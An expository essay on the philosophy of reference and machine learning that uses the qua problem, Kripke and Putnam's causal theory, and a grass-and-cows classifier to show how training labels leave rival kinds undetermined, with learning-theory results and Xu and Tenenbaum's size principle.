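# Kinds that coincide on the training data and the extension of learned concepts

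## Reference by causal contact and the qua problem

People learn many words from examples and then apply them to new things. A child who has met a dozen dogs can wonder whether the animal next door is a dog, and the question has a right answer. Philosophers call the full set of things to which a word or concept correctly applies its *extension*. The theory of reference is the branch of philosophy concerned with what gives a word its extension. The same question comes up in machine learning, where a system learns from labelled examples and then sorts new cases. In both settings the examples belong to many classes at once. The cows in a set of photographs are also mammals, and they may all be standing on grass. When such classes have the same members among the examples but different members elsewhere, the examples alone do not show which class the learner's concept stands for.

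A *concept* here is whatever a thinker or a trained system uses to sort things into those that fall under it and those that do not. Two different concepts can have the same extension. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam contrasts the concept of a creature with a heart and the concept of a creature with a kidney. If every animal that has one organ also has the other, these concepts cover exactly the same animals even though they are different.

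A *kind* is a class of things that share a nature or a property, so cows, mammals and things on grass are all kinds. Some philosophers use the word more strictly. Crane (2021), in *Two approaches to natural kinds*, distinguishes philosophers of science, who mean categories that support inductions and explanations, from philosophers of language, who mean whatever a special group of words such as "gold" and "tiger" refers to. The looser sense suits machine learning better because a network can learn to respond to things on grass as readily as to cows.

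### Description theories and their trouble

Until the 1970s, the usual account of reference was that speakers associate a description with a word, and the word refers to whatever fits that description. In the version that goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, "Gödel" refers to the person who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, because that is the description competent speakers associate with the name. Later versions replaced the single description with a cluster, so that a name referred to whatever fit most of the descriptions, with some counting more than others.

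In *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures he gave at Princeton in January 1970, Kripke (1980) argued that ordinary speakers seldom have a description that picks out the person they are naming. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may be able to say only that he is a physicist or something. That is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann, yet the speaker is talking about Feynman. Other speakers have a description that fits the wrong person. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for arithmetic, which Kripke had heard were first Richard Dedekind's. The description theory implies that these people are talking about Dedekind, but they are plainly talking about Peano. Kripke also argued that "Gödel" would not name a dead man called Schmidt even if Gödel had got his famous proof from Schmidt's papers.

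A defender might switch to a safer description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke replied that this is circular. People can attribute a proof to Gödel only if they can already refer to him. If everyone's only way of referring to him is "the man to whom we attribute the proof", the description doesn't pick anyone out.

Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, calls this the argument from ignorance and error and considers it as close to a knock-down argument as philosophy has. Devitt thinks it is strong because the cases are so ordinary. The Gödel story is invented, but people really do make the mistakes about Peano and Einstein, and anyone can think of similar ones. The argument also applies to words other than names. Most people who use the word "elm" could not describe elms well enough to tell them from other trees, but their word still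 means elms (the example is Putnam's).

Some description theorists responded by including the rival account in the description. They proposed that a speaker associates "Feynman" with "the person who stands in relation R to my use of this name", where R is whatever relation the best non-descriptive theory proposes. Devitt objects that speakers would have to know what R is, which even theorists of reference cannot be sure of. He also objects that if the name does stand in relation R to Feynman, R already explains the reference and the description adds nothing.

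### Dubbing and borrowing

Kripke proposed that a causal and historical relation connects a name to its bearer. Feynman's parents name him and talk about him to friends, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. A person at the far end of this chain refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to him, whatever that person believes about him. Someone first introduces a term in a *dubbing*, which Kripke called a baptism and Devitt calls a grounding, usually with the thing present. Later speakers then take the term over from earlier ones, which is called *reference borrowing*.

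Speakers can borrow a name even if they forget or misremember where they picked it up. On Kripke's account, they need only intend, when they learn the name, to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition, although a causal chain connects the aardvark's name to the emperor. Kripke offered the account as a better picture than the description theory, but admitted that it did not give a full set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

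He extended the picture to words for natural kinds. Suppose somebody introduces "gold" as the word for the substance that makes up the items over there, or almost all of them. The "almost all" allows for a few lumps of iron pyrites in the pile, which later investigators will reject as not really gold. The first speakers' beliefs about gold do not decide what counts as gold. They took it to be yellow, but if the colour had turned out to be an optical illusion, people would have concluded that gold is blue, not that there was no gold. Similarly, an animal with every outward mark of a tiger would not be a tiger if dissection showed it to be a reptile. Devitt, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), says that a natural-kind word covers everything with the same sort of internal structure as the samples.

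Putnam reached much the same view independently. His best-known argument (Putnam 1973) imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where the rivers and seas hold a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same in both places, but would correct themselves after analysing the liquid. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam asks why "water" had the same extension in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, as in 1950. He answers that a person who points at a glass and says that this liquid is called water presupposes that it is the same liquid as most of what speakers have called "water" on other occasions. The stuff itself determines which liquid that is, even if nobody present knows.

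This **causal theory of reference** explains how people can be ignorant or wrong about a thing and still talk about it. It also appealed to philosophers who wanted to explain meaning in physical terms. A description is made of words or thoughts whose own reference needs explaining, and causal contact seemed to avoid this regress.

### One sample, many kinds

The account depends on the phrase "the same kind as the sample", but any sample belongs to many kinds. In a footnote, Kripke reports a similar worry from Peter Geach, who held that every act of pointing is ambiguous, so someone who names Nixon by pointing at him has to add "that man", or the hearer might take the name to belong to a nose. Kripke took no position on this, though he remarked that the added word might turn out to be false of the thing named. Kim Sterelny gave the difficulty its present name, the *qua problem* ("qua" is Latin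 for "as"), in the article "Natural Kind Terms" (1983). Devitt and Sterelny discussed it at length in their textbook *Language and Reality* (1987, second edition 1999).

*The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić, 2019) illustrates the qua problem with the word "horse". A speaker introduces the word in front of one or more horses. These animals are also mammals and vertebrates, and one of them may be somebody's pet. The problem is to explain why the word attaches to them as horses, so that it covers all other horses and nothing else. Causal contact alone doesn't explain this, because the speaker was in causal contact with a mammal just as much as with a horse.

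Sterelny's article, as Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, summarises it, finds the gap at three points:

1. *Individual or property.* A person who faces a tiger and says "I name this 'tiger'" may have introduced a word for a kind of animal, or may have given one animal a name of its own. The contact is the same either way.
2. *Which individual.* Devitt's stock example is a cat called Nana. Whoever named her may have seen only part of her, as she peered round a corner, and saw her only for a while. Something has to explain why "Nana" names the whole cat through her whole life and not the visible part, or the cat during those few seconds.
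3. *Which property.* If the speaker at the tiger's cage did introduce a general word, it might cover tigers, or cats of every species, or mammals, or all animals.

For learned concepts, the important question is *breadth*, meaning which of the sample's many kinds, wide or narrow, the term covers. Training examples leave this question open. They do largely remove the doubt about whether the term names an individual or a property instead of a kind, because thousands of pictures of different animals under one label do not look like an attempt to name a single animal.

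The qua problem is easy to confuse with the more general puzzle of how contact with a few things can make a word apply to things nobody has encountered. In *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Papic attributes that formulation to Richard Miller and points out that Devitt and Sterelny's does not need it. Their problem would remain even if the speaker had encountered every tiger in the world, since all of those tigers would still be mammals. In machine learning the two puzzles occur together, because the kinds that cause trouble coincide on every example the system has encountered and differ only on examples it has not.

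The speaker could solve this problem by having a rough description in mind, such as "this species of animal", while causal contact determines which species is named. Devitt and Sterelny moved some way towards such a mixed theory, but uneasily, because it brings back the descriptions that the causal theory was meant to avoid. If cats were really demons, as in another of Kripke's cases, the mixed theory would imply that a person who took them for a species of animal had failed to name them.

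### The cow classifier

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) ask whether people and AI systems can share concepts. They draw on externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The causal theory of reference is a form of externalism. A simple image classifier is the clearest test case for it, since the classifier has had contact with samples and starts out with no descriptions of them.

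In supervised training, developers collect photographs and people label each one, here 1 for "cow" and 0 for "not cow". The classifier is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in the brightness and colour of every pixel and outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture shows a cow. A second function, the loss, measures how far each output is from the label. A common choice is −log *p* when the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when it is 0. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.9 for a picture labelled "cow" gives a loss of about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives about 2.3. A training program works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of steps, the outputs on the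 training photographs are close to the labels. The developers then stop changing the weights and run the network on new pictures.

Suppose now that in the training photographs every cow stands on grass, and that no other picture shows any grass. The other pictures show cars, kitchens, boats in harbours and dogs on pavements. None of them shows a horse or a sheep, or a model of a cow, and somebody took all of them before 2030. The following five kinds then have exactly the same members among the things photographed:

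- cows;
- hoofed mammals;
- things on grass;
- things that look like cows, whether or not they are;
- things that are either cows photographed before 2030 or boats photographed in 2030 or later.

The last is a contrived kind modeled on "grue", a predicate the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented to challenge theories of induction. This absurd-looking kind fits every training photograph as well as "cow" does.

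Let *T* be the set of things in the training photographs. Two kinds *A* and *B* are *coextensive on the training data* when they have the same members in *T* (*A* ∩ *T* = *B* ∩ *T*), and they are *rival kinds* when they also differ outside *T* (*A* ≠ *B*). A network that answered "cow" to all and only the things on grass would have labeled every training photograph correctly, and so would a network that answered "cow" to all and only the cows. The two networks would label a new photograph differently if it showed a cow off grass or something other than a cow on grass. In the table, the first four pictures date from before 2030, and only the dog is on grass.

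| Kind | Cow on a beach | Horse in a stable | Dog on a lawn | Fibreglass cow in a shop | Boat at sea in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Hoofed mammal | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Thing on grass | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Cow-looking thing | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Cow before 2030, boat from 2030 | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The *intended kind* is the one that the people who labelled the photographs had in mind, presumably cows. The *tracked kind* is the one whose members the trained network responds to, in new pictures as well as old. If the network answers "cow" to the dog on the lawn and "not cow" to the cow on the beach, and follows the same pattern on other pictures, the intended kind is cow and the tracked kind is thing on grass. Finding the tracked kind takes experiments, and the answer may be untidy because a real network can respond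 to a mixture of outlines and textures that no language has a word for.

The kind that the network tracks may differ from the extension of its concept, just as a person's habits of speech don't settle what their words mean. If a prospector uses "gold" for both gold and pyrites, the word still means gold on Kripke's account, and the prospector often misapplies it. The network that answers "cow" to the dog on the lawn might have a concept of cows and be misapplying it. Or it might have a concept of things on grass and be applying it correctly, under a label that its makers understand differently. Both interpretations fit the network's outputs for every picture in the table, but they differ on which outputs are errors. Settling that requires knowing the concept's extension.

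## What training passes from examples to a learned concept

If causal contact gives an image classifier's output an extension, some part of its training has to do what a dubbing does for a speaker, since nobody points at a cow for the classifier and says what it is. Cappelen and Dever develop this idea for an imaginary credit-scoring system called SmartCredit, which a bank has trained on many old loan files. When a customer named Lucie applies for a mortgage, SmartCredit classes her as high risk. They ask what makes that output stand for the property of being high risk.

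### Training as a dubbing

Kripke's account, as it stands, does not fit SmartCredit. The system never points at anything and does not intend to refer. It also does not borrow a word in Kripke's sense, because it does not intend to use the word as earlier speakers did. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more abstract description of dubbing that leaves out what is peculiar to humans. SmartCredit learns as the cow classifier does, from files that programmers have labelled "high risk" or "low risk". Cappelen and Dever propose, under the name *AI Anchoring*, that this training ties the output to high risk because the scoring function (another name for the loss) gave good scores for matching the "high risk" labels and bad scores for not matching them.

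This leaves open which property the labels stand for. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer called Pat who uses the bank's records to label people who defaulted "high risk" and people who repaid "low risk". Among thousands of files, Pat mistakenly labels three people who never defaulted, A, B and C, "high risk". One version of AI Anchoring ties the output to the property shared by all the cases with the same label. The people labelled "high risk" do not all have the property of being high risk, since A, B and C lack it, but they all have the property of being either high risk or one of A, B and C. Another version ties the output to the property that the labeller intends to label, so the output still stands for high risk despite Pat's three mistakes.

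Pat might also invent some borrowers to enlarge the collection and label them by judgement. There is no fact about whether an invented borrower is high risk, so the invented cases may have nothing in common except that Pat would consider such people high risk.

The shared-property version has a more serious difficulty, even if Pat makes no mistakes and invents nobody. Suppose every defaulter in the records rented their home and nobody else did. The people labelled "high risk" then share the properties of being high risk and being a tenant. The definition refers to "the property" they share, but they share more than one. This is the same qua problem that arose with horses. Pat's intention does pick out one property, but it is not part of the training process.

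### The choice of scoring function

Cappelen and Dever find that the choice of scoring rule is also open. SmartCredit outputs a probability *p* that a person is high risk, and the label *y* is 1 or 0. The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)². The log loss, which was used for the cow classifier, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If SmartCredit's output for a defaulter falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2 per cent, from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log loss rises by 50 per cent, from 4.6 to 6.9.

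Suppose SmartCredit is often confident and wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin. One possible theory is that its output stands for the simplest property that reliably gets a low Brier score against the labels. Another uses log loss instead of the Brier score. Cappelen and Dever imagine that the output stands for being high risk on the Brier theory, but for being either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk person of some other sort on the log-loss theory. The two theories would then give different accounts of what the same system represents.

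To choose between them, Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson and prefer whichever theory gives the system's interpreters more knowledge. Which theory that is depends on whether the bank lends to bitcoin speculators. If it never lends to them, its staff learn more from an output that means "high risk", because that is a good reason to refuse other applicants. If it does lend to them, the other reading has something in its favour, because it makes the output true of speculators more often. Cappelen and Dever also find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people settle on ways of interpreting these systems.

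The bitcoin example works because the two properties apply to different sets of training files. A speculator who repaid a loan has one property but not the other, so a scoring function can distinguish them. Rival kinds have the same members among the training examples, so no scoring function that compares outputs with labels can tell them apart.

### Why rival kinds leave the same weights

Suppose Ann and Ben separately label the photographs described earlier, in which every cow stands on grass and no other picture shows grass. Ann marks the pictures that show a cow, and Ben marks the pictures that show something on grass. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 when picture *x* shows a cow and 0 otherwise, and let *g*(*x*) be 1 when it shows something on grass and 0 otherwise.

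1. For every training picture *xᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*) = *g*(*xᵢ*). Ann and Ben therefore write down the same label *yᵢ*.
2. The average loss of a network with weights *w* is *L*(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*p_w*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), where *p_w*(*xᵢ*) is the network's output for picture *xᵢ* and ℓ is the loss on one picture. The rules *f* and *g* enter this formula only through the labels, so *L* is the same function for Ann as for Ben.
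3. The *gradient* ∇*L*(*w*) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Since the loss functions are identical, so are the gradients at every setting of the weights.
4. Each training step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where η is the size of the step. If both networks start with the same weights, they have the same weights after one step, and therefore after two, and so on to the end.

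In practice a program uses a number called the seed to pick the starting weights and the order of the pictures at random. Ann and Ben get identical networks if they use the same seed and different ones if they don't. The difference has nothing to do with cows or grass, and Ann was as likely as Ben to get either network.

The argument does not depend on neural networks or on a particular loss. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, base their proofs on its general form, that a deterministic learner given the same labelled examples must return the same rule, whichever rule produced the labels. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes the same point with a simple linear model. Some of the model's input features keep their relation to the label when conditions change, and others do not. A model fitted only to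 the training distribution cannot distinguish the two sorts, because both play a similar role in producing the data.

The argument works only if Ann and Ben label the same photographs. If they had each taken their own, Ann might have photographed a cow on a beach, and the training sets would have differed. The argument also doesn't show that the network is neutral between cows and things on grass. The network will give some output for a cow on a beach, and its inductive bias strongly influences which one. Cappelen and Dever note that two systems with a random element can train on the same data and then classify new cases differently.

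### Counting the rules that fit

A small example shows how much a set of labels can leave undetermined. Suppose four yes-or-no features describe each picture: whether the thing in it is hoofed, whether that thing is on grass, whether the picture shows daylight, and whether the picture is a close-up. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs. The training set contains the eight inputs for which "hoofed" and "on grass" have the same answer.

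| Thing in the picture | Number of inputs | Training label | "Hoofed" | "On grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoofed and on grass | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Neither | 4 | no | no | no |
| Hoofed, not on grass | 4 | none | yes | no |
| On grass, not hoofed | 4 | none | no | yes |

A rule assigns yes or no to each of the 16 inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The labels fix eight of these assignments, so 2⁸ = 256 rules still fit. They include "hoofed", "on grass", "both" and "either", and many that have no short name. For any unlabelled input, the 256 rules split evenly between yes and no.

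A learner could consider fewer rules, such as only those that use a single feature. There are eight of these, because each feature can count for or against. The training labels eliminate all but two, "hoofed" and "on grass", which give different answers on every unlabelled input.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses a similar example about bowls of oatmeal to explain results that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Whatever answers a learner gives for the eight unlabelled inputs, exactly one of the 256 rules agrees with all of them, eight rules agree with seven, and 70 agree with four. Averaged over all 256 rules, every learner is right half the time, including one that reverses a sensible method's answers. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

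That conclusion assumes that every possible labelling is equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object, as earlier critics did, that under this assumption the observed cases carry no information about the others, which makes learning impossible. They do not think Wolpert gave a good reason to accept it. They defend a weaker result that doesn't need the assumption. For every method that derives a rule from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. In one textbook version, the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs and its average error is above one quarter, while another learner makes no errors.

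Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this to mean that every such method has an inductive bias. They don't see this as a threat to machine learning, because many standard methods ask the user to supply the bias as a class of candidate rules, and theorists can then show that a method does well relative to that class. This is a reasonable defence of the methods, but it doesn't help decide between rival kinds when both are in the class, as the single-feature learner shows.

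### More data from the same source

A larger training set can help distinguish *f* from *g* only if its source sometimes supplies examples on which they disagree. Let *d* be the probability that *f* and *g* disagree on an example from the training distribution. The probability that a sample of *n* independent examples contains no such case is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If the source never supplies a cow off grass, or anything else on grass, *d* is 0 and this probability is 1 for every *n*. Ten million more photographs from the same source would still leave Ann and Ben with identical labels.

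The standard guarantees of learning theory are compatible with this. A typical one concerns a finite class of *N* rules, one of which is correct, and a learner that always returns a rule that fits its sample. If the sample has at least (1/ε) ln(*N*/δ) examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's rule has an error rate of at most ε on new examples *from the same distribution*. For the 65,536 rules in the example above, 1,409 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

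Suppose those 1,409 examples all come from the eight labelled inputs. The guarantee holds, and each of the 256 rules satisfies it with no errors on that distribution. If the system is then given all 16 inputs equally often, it may be wrong half the time. In an ordinary case of this kind from Yang and colleagues, a model can fit its training data on five-digit addition perfectly and fail on six-digit numbers, because it has learned a pattern in the data other than the rule for addition.

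The same thing happens when a system learns from rewards. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. On test levels from a changed set of environments, it got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time. That rate may overstate how well it learned to seek the coin, since an agent that only runs to the right can bump into a coin on the way.

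### One counterexample in a hundred

When *d* is above zero, a larger sample is more likely to include an example that separates the rivals. If one example in a hundred does so, a sample of 100 has about a 37 per cent chance of missing all such examples, and a sample of 299 has a less than 5 per cent chance.

A single counterexample can also have a large effect on training. Suppose one of 100 photographs shows a cow on a beach, with the label "cow". A network that follows the grass, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99, has an average log loss of 0.056. A network that follows the cows with the same confidence has an average loss of 0.010. The beach picture accounts for 82 per cent of the grass-following network's loss. It also has a large effect on the gradient. For each picture, the slope of the log loss with respect to the network's raw score, before conversion to a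 probability, is the predicted probability minus the label, *p* − *y*. The slope is 0.99 in size for the beach picture and 0.01 for each of the others, so the beach picture's slope equals the total size of the other 99.

The counterexample rules out "thing on grass" but not "thing on grass, or the animal in that beach photograph", which resembles Pat's rule, "high risk or one of A, B and C". In the example with four features, a ninth label cuts the number of rules that fit from 256 to 128. Experiments are needed to show whether a network learns a general lesson from an exception or merely memorises it.

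In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared at a random place. The more often it did, the less often the agent missed the coin and ran on to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough to produce agents that could find coins anywhere.

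No fixed proportion of counterexamples works in general. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) varied the share of training questions on which an easy but unintended rule fails, keeping the total number of questions the same. The share a model needed depended on the rule, and was smaller for rules that models learn easily. Counterexamples can also be introduced after the initial training. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) tested this on an image classifier that relied on a small patch in the picture. Adding the patch changed its answer for 33.5 per cent of test images. Further training on relevant counterexamples cut this to about 10 per cent, well below the rate after further training on matched pictures without the patch. A classifier that had never learned to rely on the patch changed its answer for only 1.2 per cent.

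These experiments suggest that the choice of examples matters more than their number. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) goes further and proves that training on exactly the distribution a system will face is not always best. The proof applies to learners that run in a reasonable time, and it assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Pérez-Guijarro constructs rules that each depend on a hidden key. The labels on almost all inputs are useless to such a learner, but the labels on a few special inputs reveal the key. A learner trained only on the special inputs can read off the key and then label every input correctly, whereas one trained on typical inputs almost never sees a special one. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that examples of this kind are artificial, and a learner with unlimited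 computing time would not need the special inputs.

### Impossibility results for new distributions

People often know something about the conditions in which a system will work, even if they have no labels from there. They may have unlabelled photographs of animals on beaches, for example. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked when that is enough. Their learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from a target distribution, and has to do well on the target. They considered three assumptions:

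- *Same labelling rule.* Any given input would have the same label in the source and in the target. This is the *covariate shift* assumption.
- *Similar inputs.* The source and target distributions are close to each other, by a measure that depends on the class of candidate rules.
- *A good joint rule.* Some rule in the class has a low error rate on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a good joint rule are together sufficient for low error on the target. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the same labelling rule combined with only one of these two conditions is not sufficient. However many examples the learner gets, there is a labelling for which it has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of at least 50% on the target.

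In their proof, Ben-David and colleagues construct two labelling rules that agree on all examples from the source and give opposite labels to all examples from the target. The learner receives the same labelled examples under both rules. Whatever labels it predicts, its error rates on the target under the two rules add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. Unlabelled examples do not help, because they are also the same under both rules.

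The positive result works because of how it measures the similarity between source and target. The distance between them is twice the largest difference between a set's probabilities in the source and in the target, taken over all sets on which two candidate rules disagree. In the example with 16 inputs, "hoofed" and "on grass" disagree on a set that has probability 0 in training and one half later, if all inputs are then equally common. The distance is therefore at least 1, on a scale that runs to 2. Assuming a small distance means assuming that candidates which coincide in training will seldom disagree later.

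Engineers sometimes train a network to represent source and target inputs so similarly that a classifier cannot tell which set an input came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that this cannot create labels for regions the source never covered. In another approach it mentions, the learner looks at the unlabelled target examples and may reject them if it cannot give an accurate rule.

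In July 2026, Yang and colleagues sharpened the impossibility results by showing that limiting the learner to a small class of candidate rules doesn't solve the problem, even if the class has only three. For any infinite set of possible inputs, any class of at least three yes-or-no rules and any number *M*, however large, there is a training set of *M* inputs from which no learner can recover every rule in the class. This is because at least two of any three rules must give the same answer on each input, since there are only two answers. Three rules form only three pairs, so at least one pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. If all *M* training inputs are ones on which that pair agrees, the learner sees the same labels under both rules and gets at least one of them wrong.

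They prove a similar result for random sampling. A training distribution can cover infinitely many inputs and still miss the ones that distinguish the rules, so no sample size is enough. If the class of rules is finite and every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, a large enough sample suffices for all the rules.

These theorems show that bad training sets exist, but not that any actual training set is one. If the possible rules are suitably limited and the examples can be chosen, a finite set of labels can determine how the rule classifies every case. Yang and colleagues cite a result about finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. If a machine has at most *q* internal states, its answers on all strings of up to 2*q* − 2 symbols determine its answers on strings of any length. For ten states, that means strings of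 up to 18 symbols.

A learner can also be right when the labels still fit more than one rule. Suppose the true rule labels every whole number "no", and each rival labels exactly one number "yes". After any finite run of "no" labels, infinitely many rivals still fit, but a learner that tries "always no" first is correct from the start. Similarly, a network that recognises cows on beaches after training may do so because of its bias, and not because anything in the training photographs ruled out grass.

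### Same weights, different histories

Ann's network and Ben's network have the same weights, but it doesn't follow that they have the same concept, or that neither concept has a definite extension. Putnam's speakers on Earth and Twin Earth can be internally alike and yet refer to different liquids. An externalist can likewise hold that Ann's network has a concept of cows and Ben's a concept of things on grass. On this view, if both networks answered "yes" to a cow on a beach, only Ann's would be right.

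Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend a view of this sort for language models. They argue that just as people who are wrong about Peano can still refer to him, a language model trained on a false sentence about him may refer to him too, although it has no access to the history of the name. They do not claim to have proved this, which in their view depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community that uses the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that words have meaning only through speakers' intentions, which they think language models lack.

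Even if the externalists are right, the history has to favour one rival over the others. In Putnam's story it does, because the two planets supply different samples, but Ann and Ben used the same photographs. Every animal labelled "yes" was both a cow and a thing on grass, so contact with one kind was also contact with the other. The two histories differ only in what Ann and Ben meant by their labels.

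A language model has one advantage because it learns the word "cow" from text that reflects centuries of use. The model may be able to borrow an extension that human speakers settled long ago, but this doesn't explain how they settled it when every cow in their own samples was also a mammal. A classifier that outputs a bare 1 could borrow the same extension only if something connected the 1 to the English word, and the photographs don't provide that connection.

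## Nested kinds and how wide a class the examples pick out

Every Holstein is a cow, every cow is a hoofed mammal, and every hoofed mammal is an animal. Kinds like these are *nested*, meaning that each lies inside the next. They are the simplest case of competing meanings that a learner can face. If a farmer points at three Holsteins and calls each of them a "fep", the label is correct whether "fep" means Holstein, cow, hoofed mammal or animal.

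More examples of feps can rule out only the narrower kinds. If the farmer also calls a brown Jersey cow a fep, the word does not mean "Holstein". But no example of a fep can rule out "animal" unless that fep is not an animal. "Cow" and "thing on grass" are easier to separate, because a positive example can rule out either one.

To rule out the wide kinds by logic alone, a learner has to find out that some animal is not a fep. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, point out that children learn words without much such evidence. This may be partly because children expect words to have a certain width. Adults almost always call a Dalmatian a dog, not a Dalmatian or an animal. Psychologists call categories at this middle level *basic-level*, narrower ones *subordinate* and wider ones *superordinate*. A learner who expects every new noun to be basic-level will guess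 right about "dog" from a single example, but will have trouble learning "Dalmatian" and "animal".

### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum proposed that learners also notice coincidences. If the farmer picked feps at random, three Holsteins in a row would be unlikely if "fep" meant animal, but certain if it meant Holstein.

Let *h* be a candidate kind and |*h*| its size. A random pick from *h* lands on any particular member with probability 1/|*h*|, so the likelihood of a set *X* of *n* independent examples is

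P(*X* | *h*) = 1/|*h*|ⁿ

if all the examples belong to *h*, and 0 if any does not. This is the **size principle**. The learner multiplies each likelihood by a prior probability P(*h*), which expresses how plausible the kind was as a meaning beforehand, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose the relative sizes of Holstein, cow and hoofed mammal are 1, 10 and 100, and the learner's prior favours cow, the basic-level kind. Only the ratios of the sizes matter, because doubling every size changes every likelihood by the same factor.

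| Candidate | Size | Prior | Likelihood of one Holstein | Probability after one | Likelihood of three Holsteins | Probability after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.329 | 1 | 0.980 |
| Cow | 10 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.658 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Hoofed mammal | 100 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 |

After one example the best guess is "cow", and after three it is "Holstein", although all three candidates still fit all the examples. With equal priors, "Holstein" would already have a probability of 90 per cent after one example, and 99.9 per cent after three. If the three feps were a Holstein, a Jersey and an Angus, "Holstein" would drop to zero and "cow" would rise to 99.98 per cent.

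To decide whether a new animal is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of the candidates that include it. For a Jersey, the total is 67 per cent after one Holstein and 2 per cent after three. The learner therefore applies the word to fewer things after seeing more examples.

### One Dalmatian and three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this prediction by asking 22 students to find objects for a puppet that spoke another language. The students saw one or three photographs labelled with a made-up name, then picked out the other things with that name from 24 more photographs. After seeing a single Dalmatian, for example, they could choose other Dalmatians, dogs of other breeds, other animals, or vegetables and vehicles. The experiment used peppers and trucks in the same way.

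After one example, the students chose 96 per cent of the subordinate matches (the other Dalmatians, in the dog trials), 76 per cent of the basic-level matches (the other dogs) and 9 per cent of the superordinate matches. After three examples of the same subordinate kind, the basic-level figure fell to 16 per cent. After three different dogs, it was 91 per cent, and after three different animals, the students chose 87 per cent of the remaining animals.

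In an experiment with 36 three- and four-year-olds, some children heard a name three times for one toy, and others heard it once for each of three similar toys. The first group extended the name to 40 per cent of the basic-level matches and the second to 6 per cent, so the children were responding to the number of different objects and not just to how often they heard the word. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people acquire the basic-level preference through experience with words, because the children's 40 per cent after a single toy is well below the adults' 76 per cent.

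A system that learns only from correlations would not show this narrowing. When three Dalmatians are labelled "fep", the word appears with Dalmatian features, dog features and animal features every time. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude that standard neural networks lack the size principle. The case of Ann and Ben leads to the same conclusion, since the loss does not depend on the size of a kind.

### Disputes over the effect

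Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suspected that the narrowing came from the layout of the task. Participants saw the three Dalmatians side by side, which makes small shared features easy to notice. With that layout, the study found the same effect in adults, who chose 48 per cent of the basic-level matches after one example and 11 per cent after three. When the three pictures appeared one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, and adults chose 31 per cent of the matches after one example and 53 per cent after three. The size principle predicts still narrower choices after six examples, but adults who saw six pictures one at a time chose 52 per cent of the matches, compared with 40 per cent after one picture. That difference was not statistically significant.

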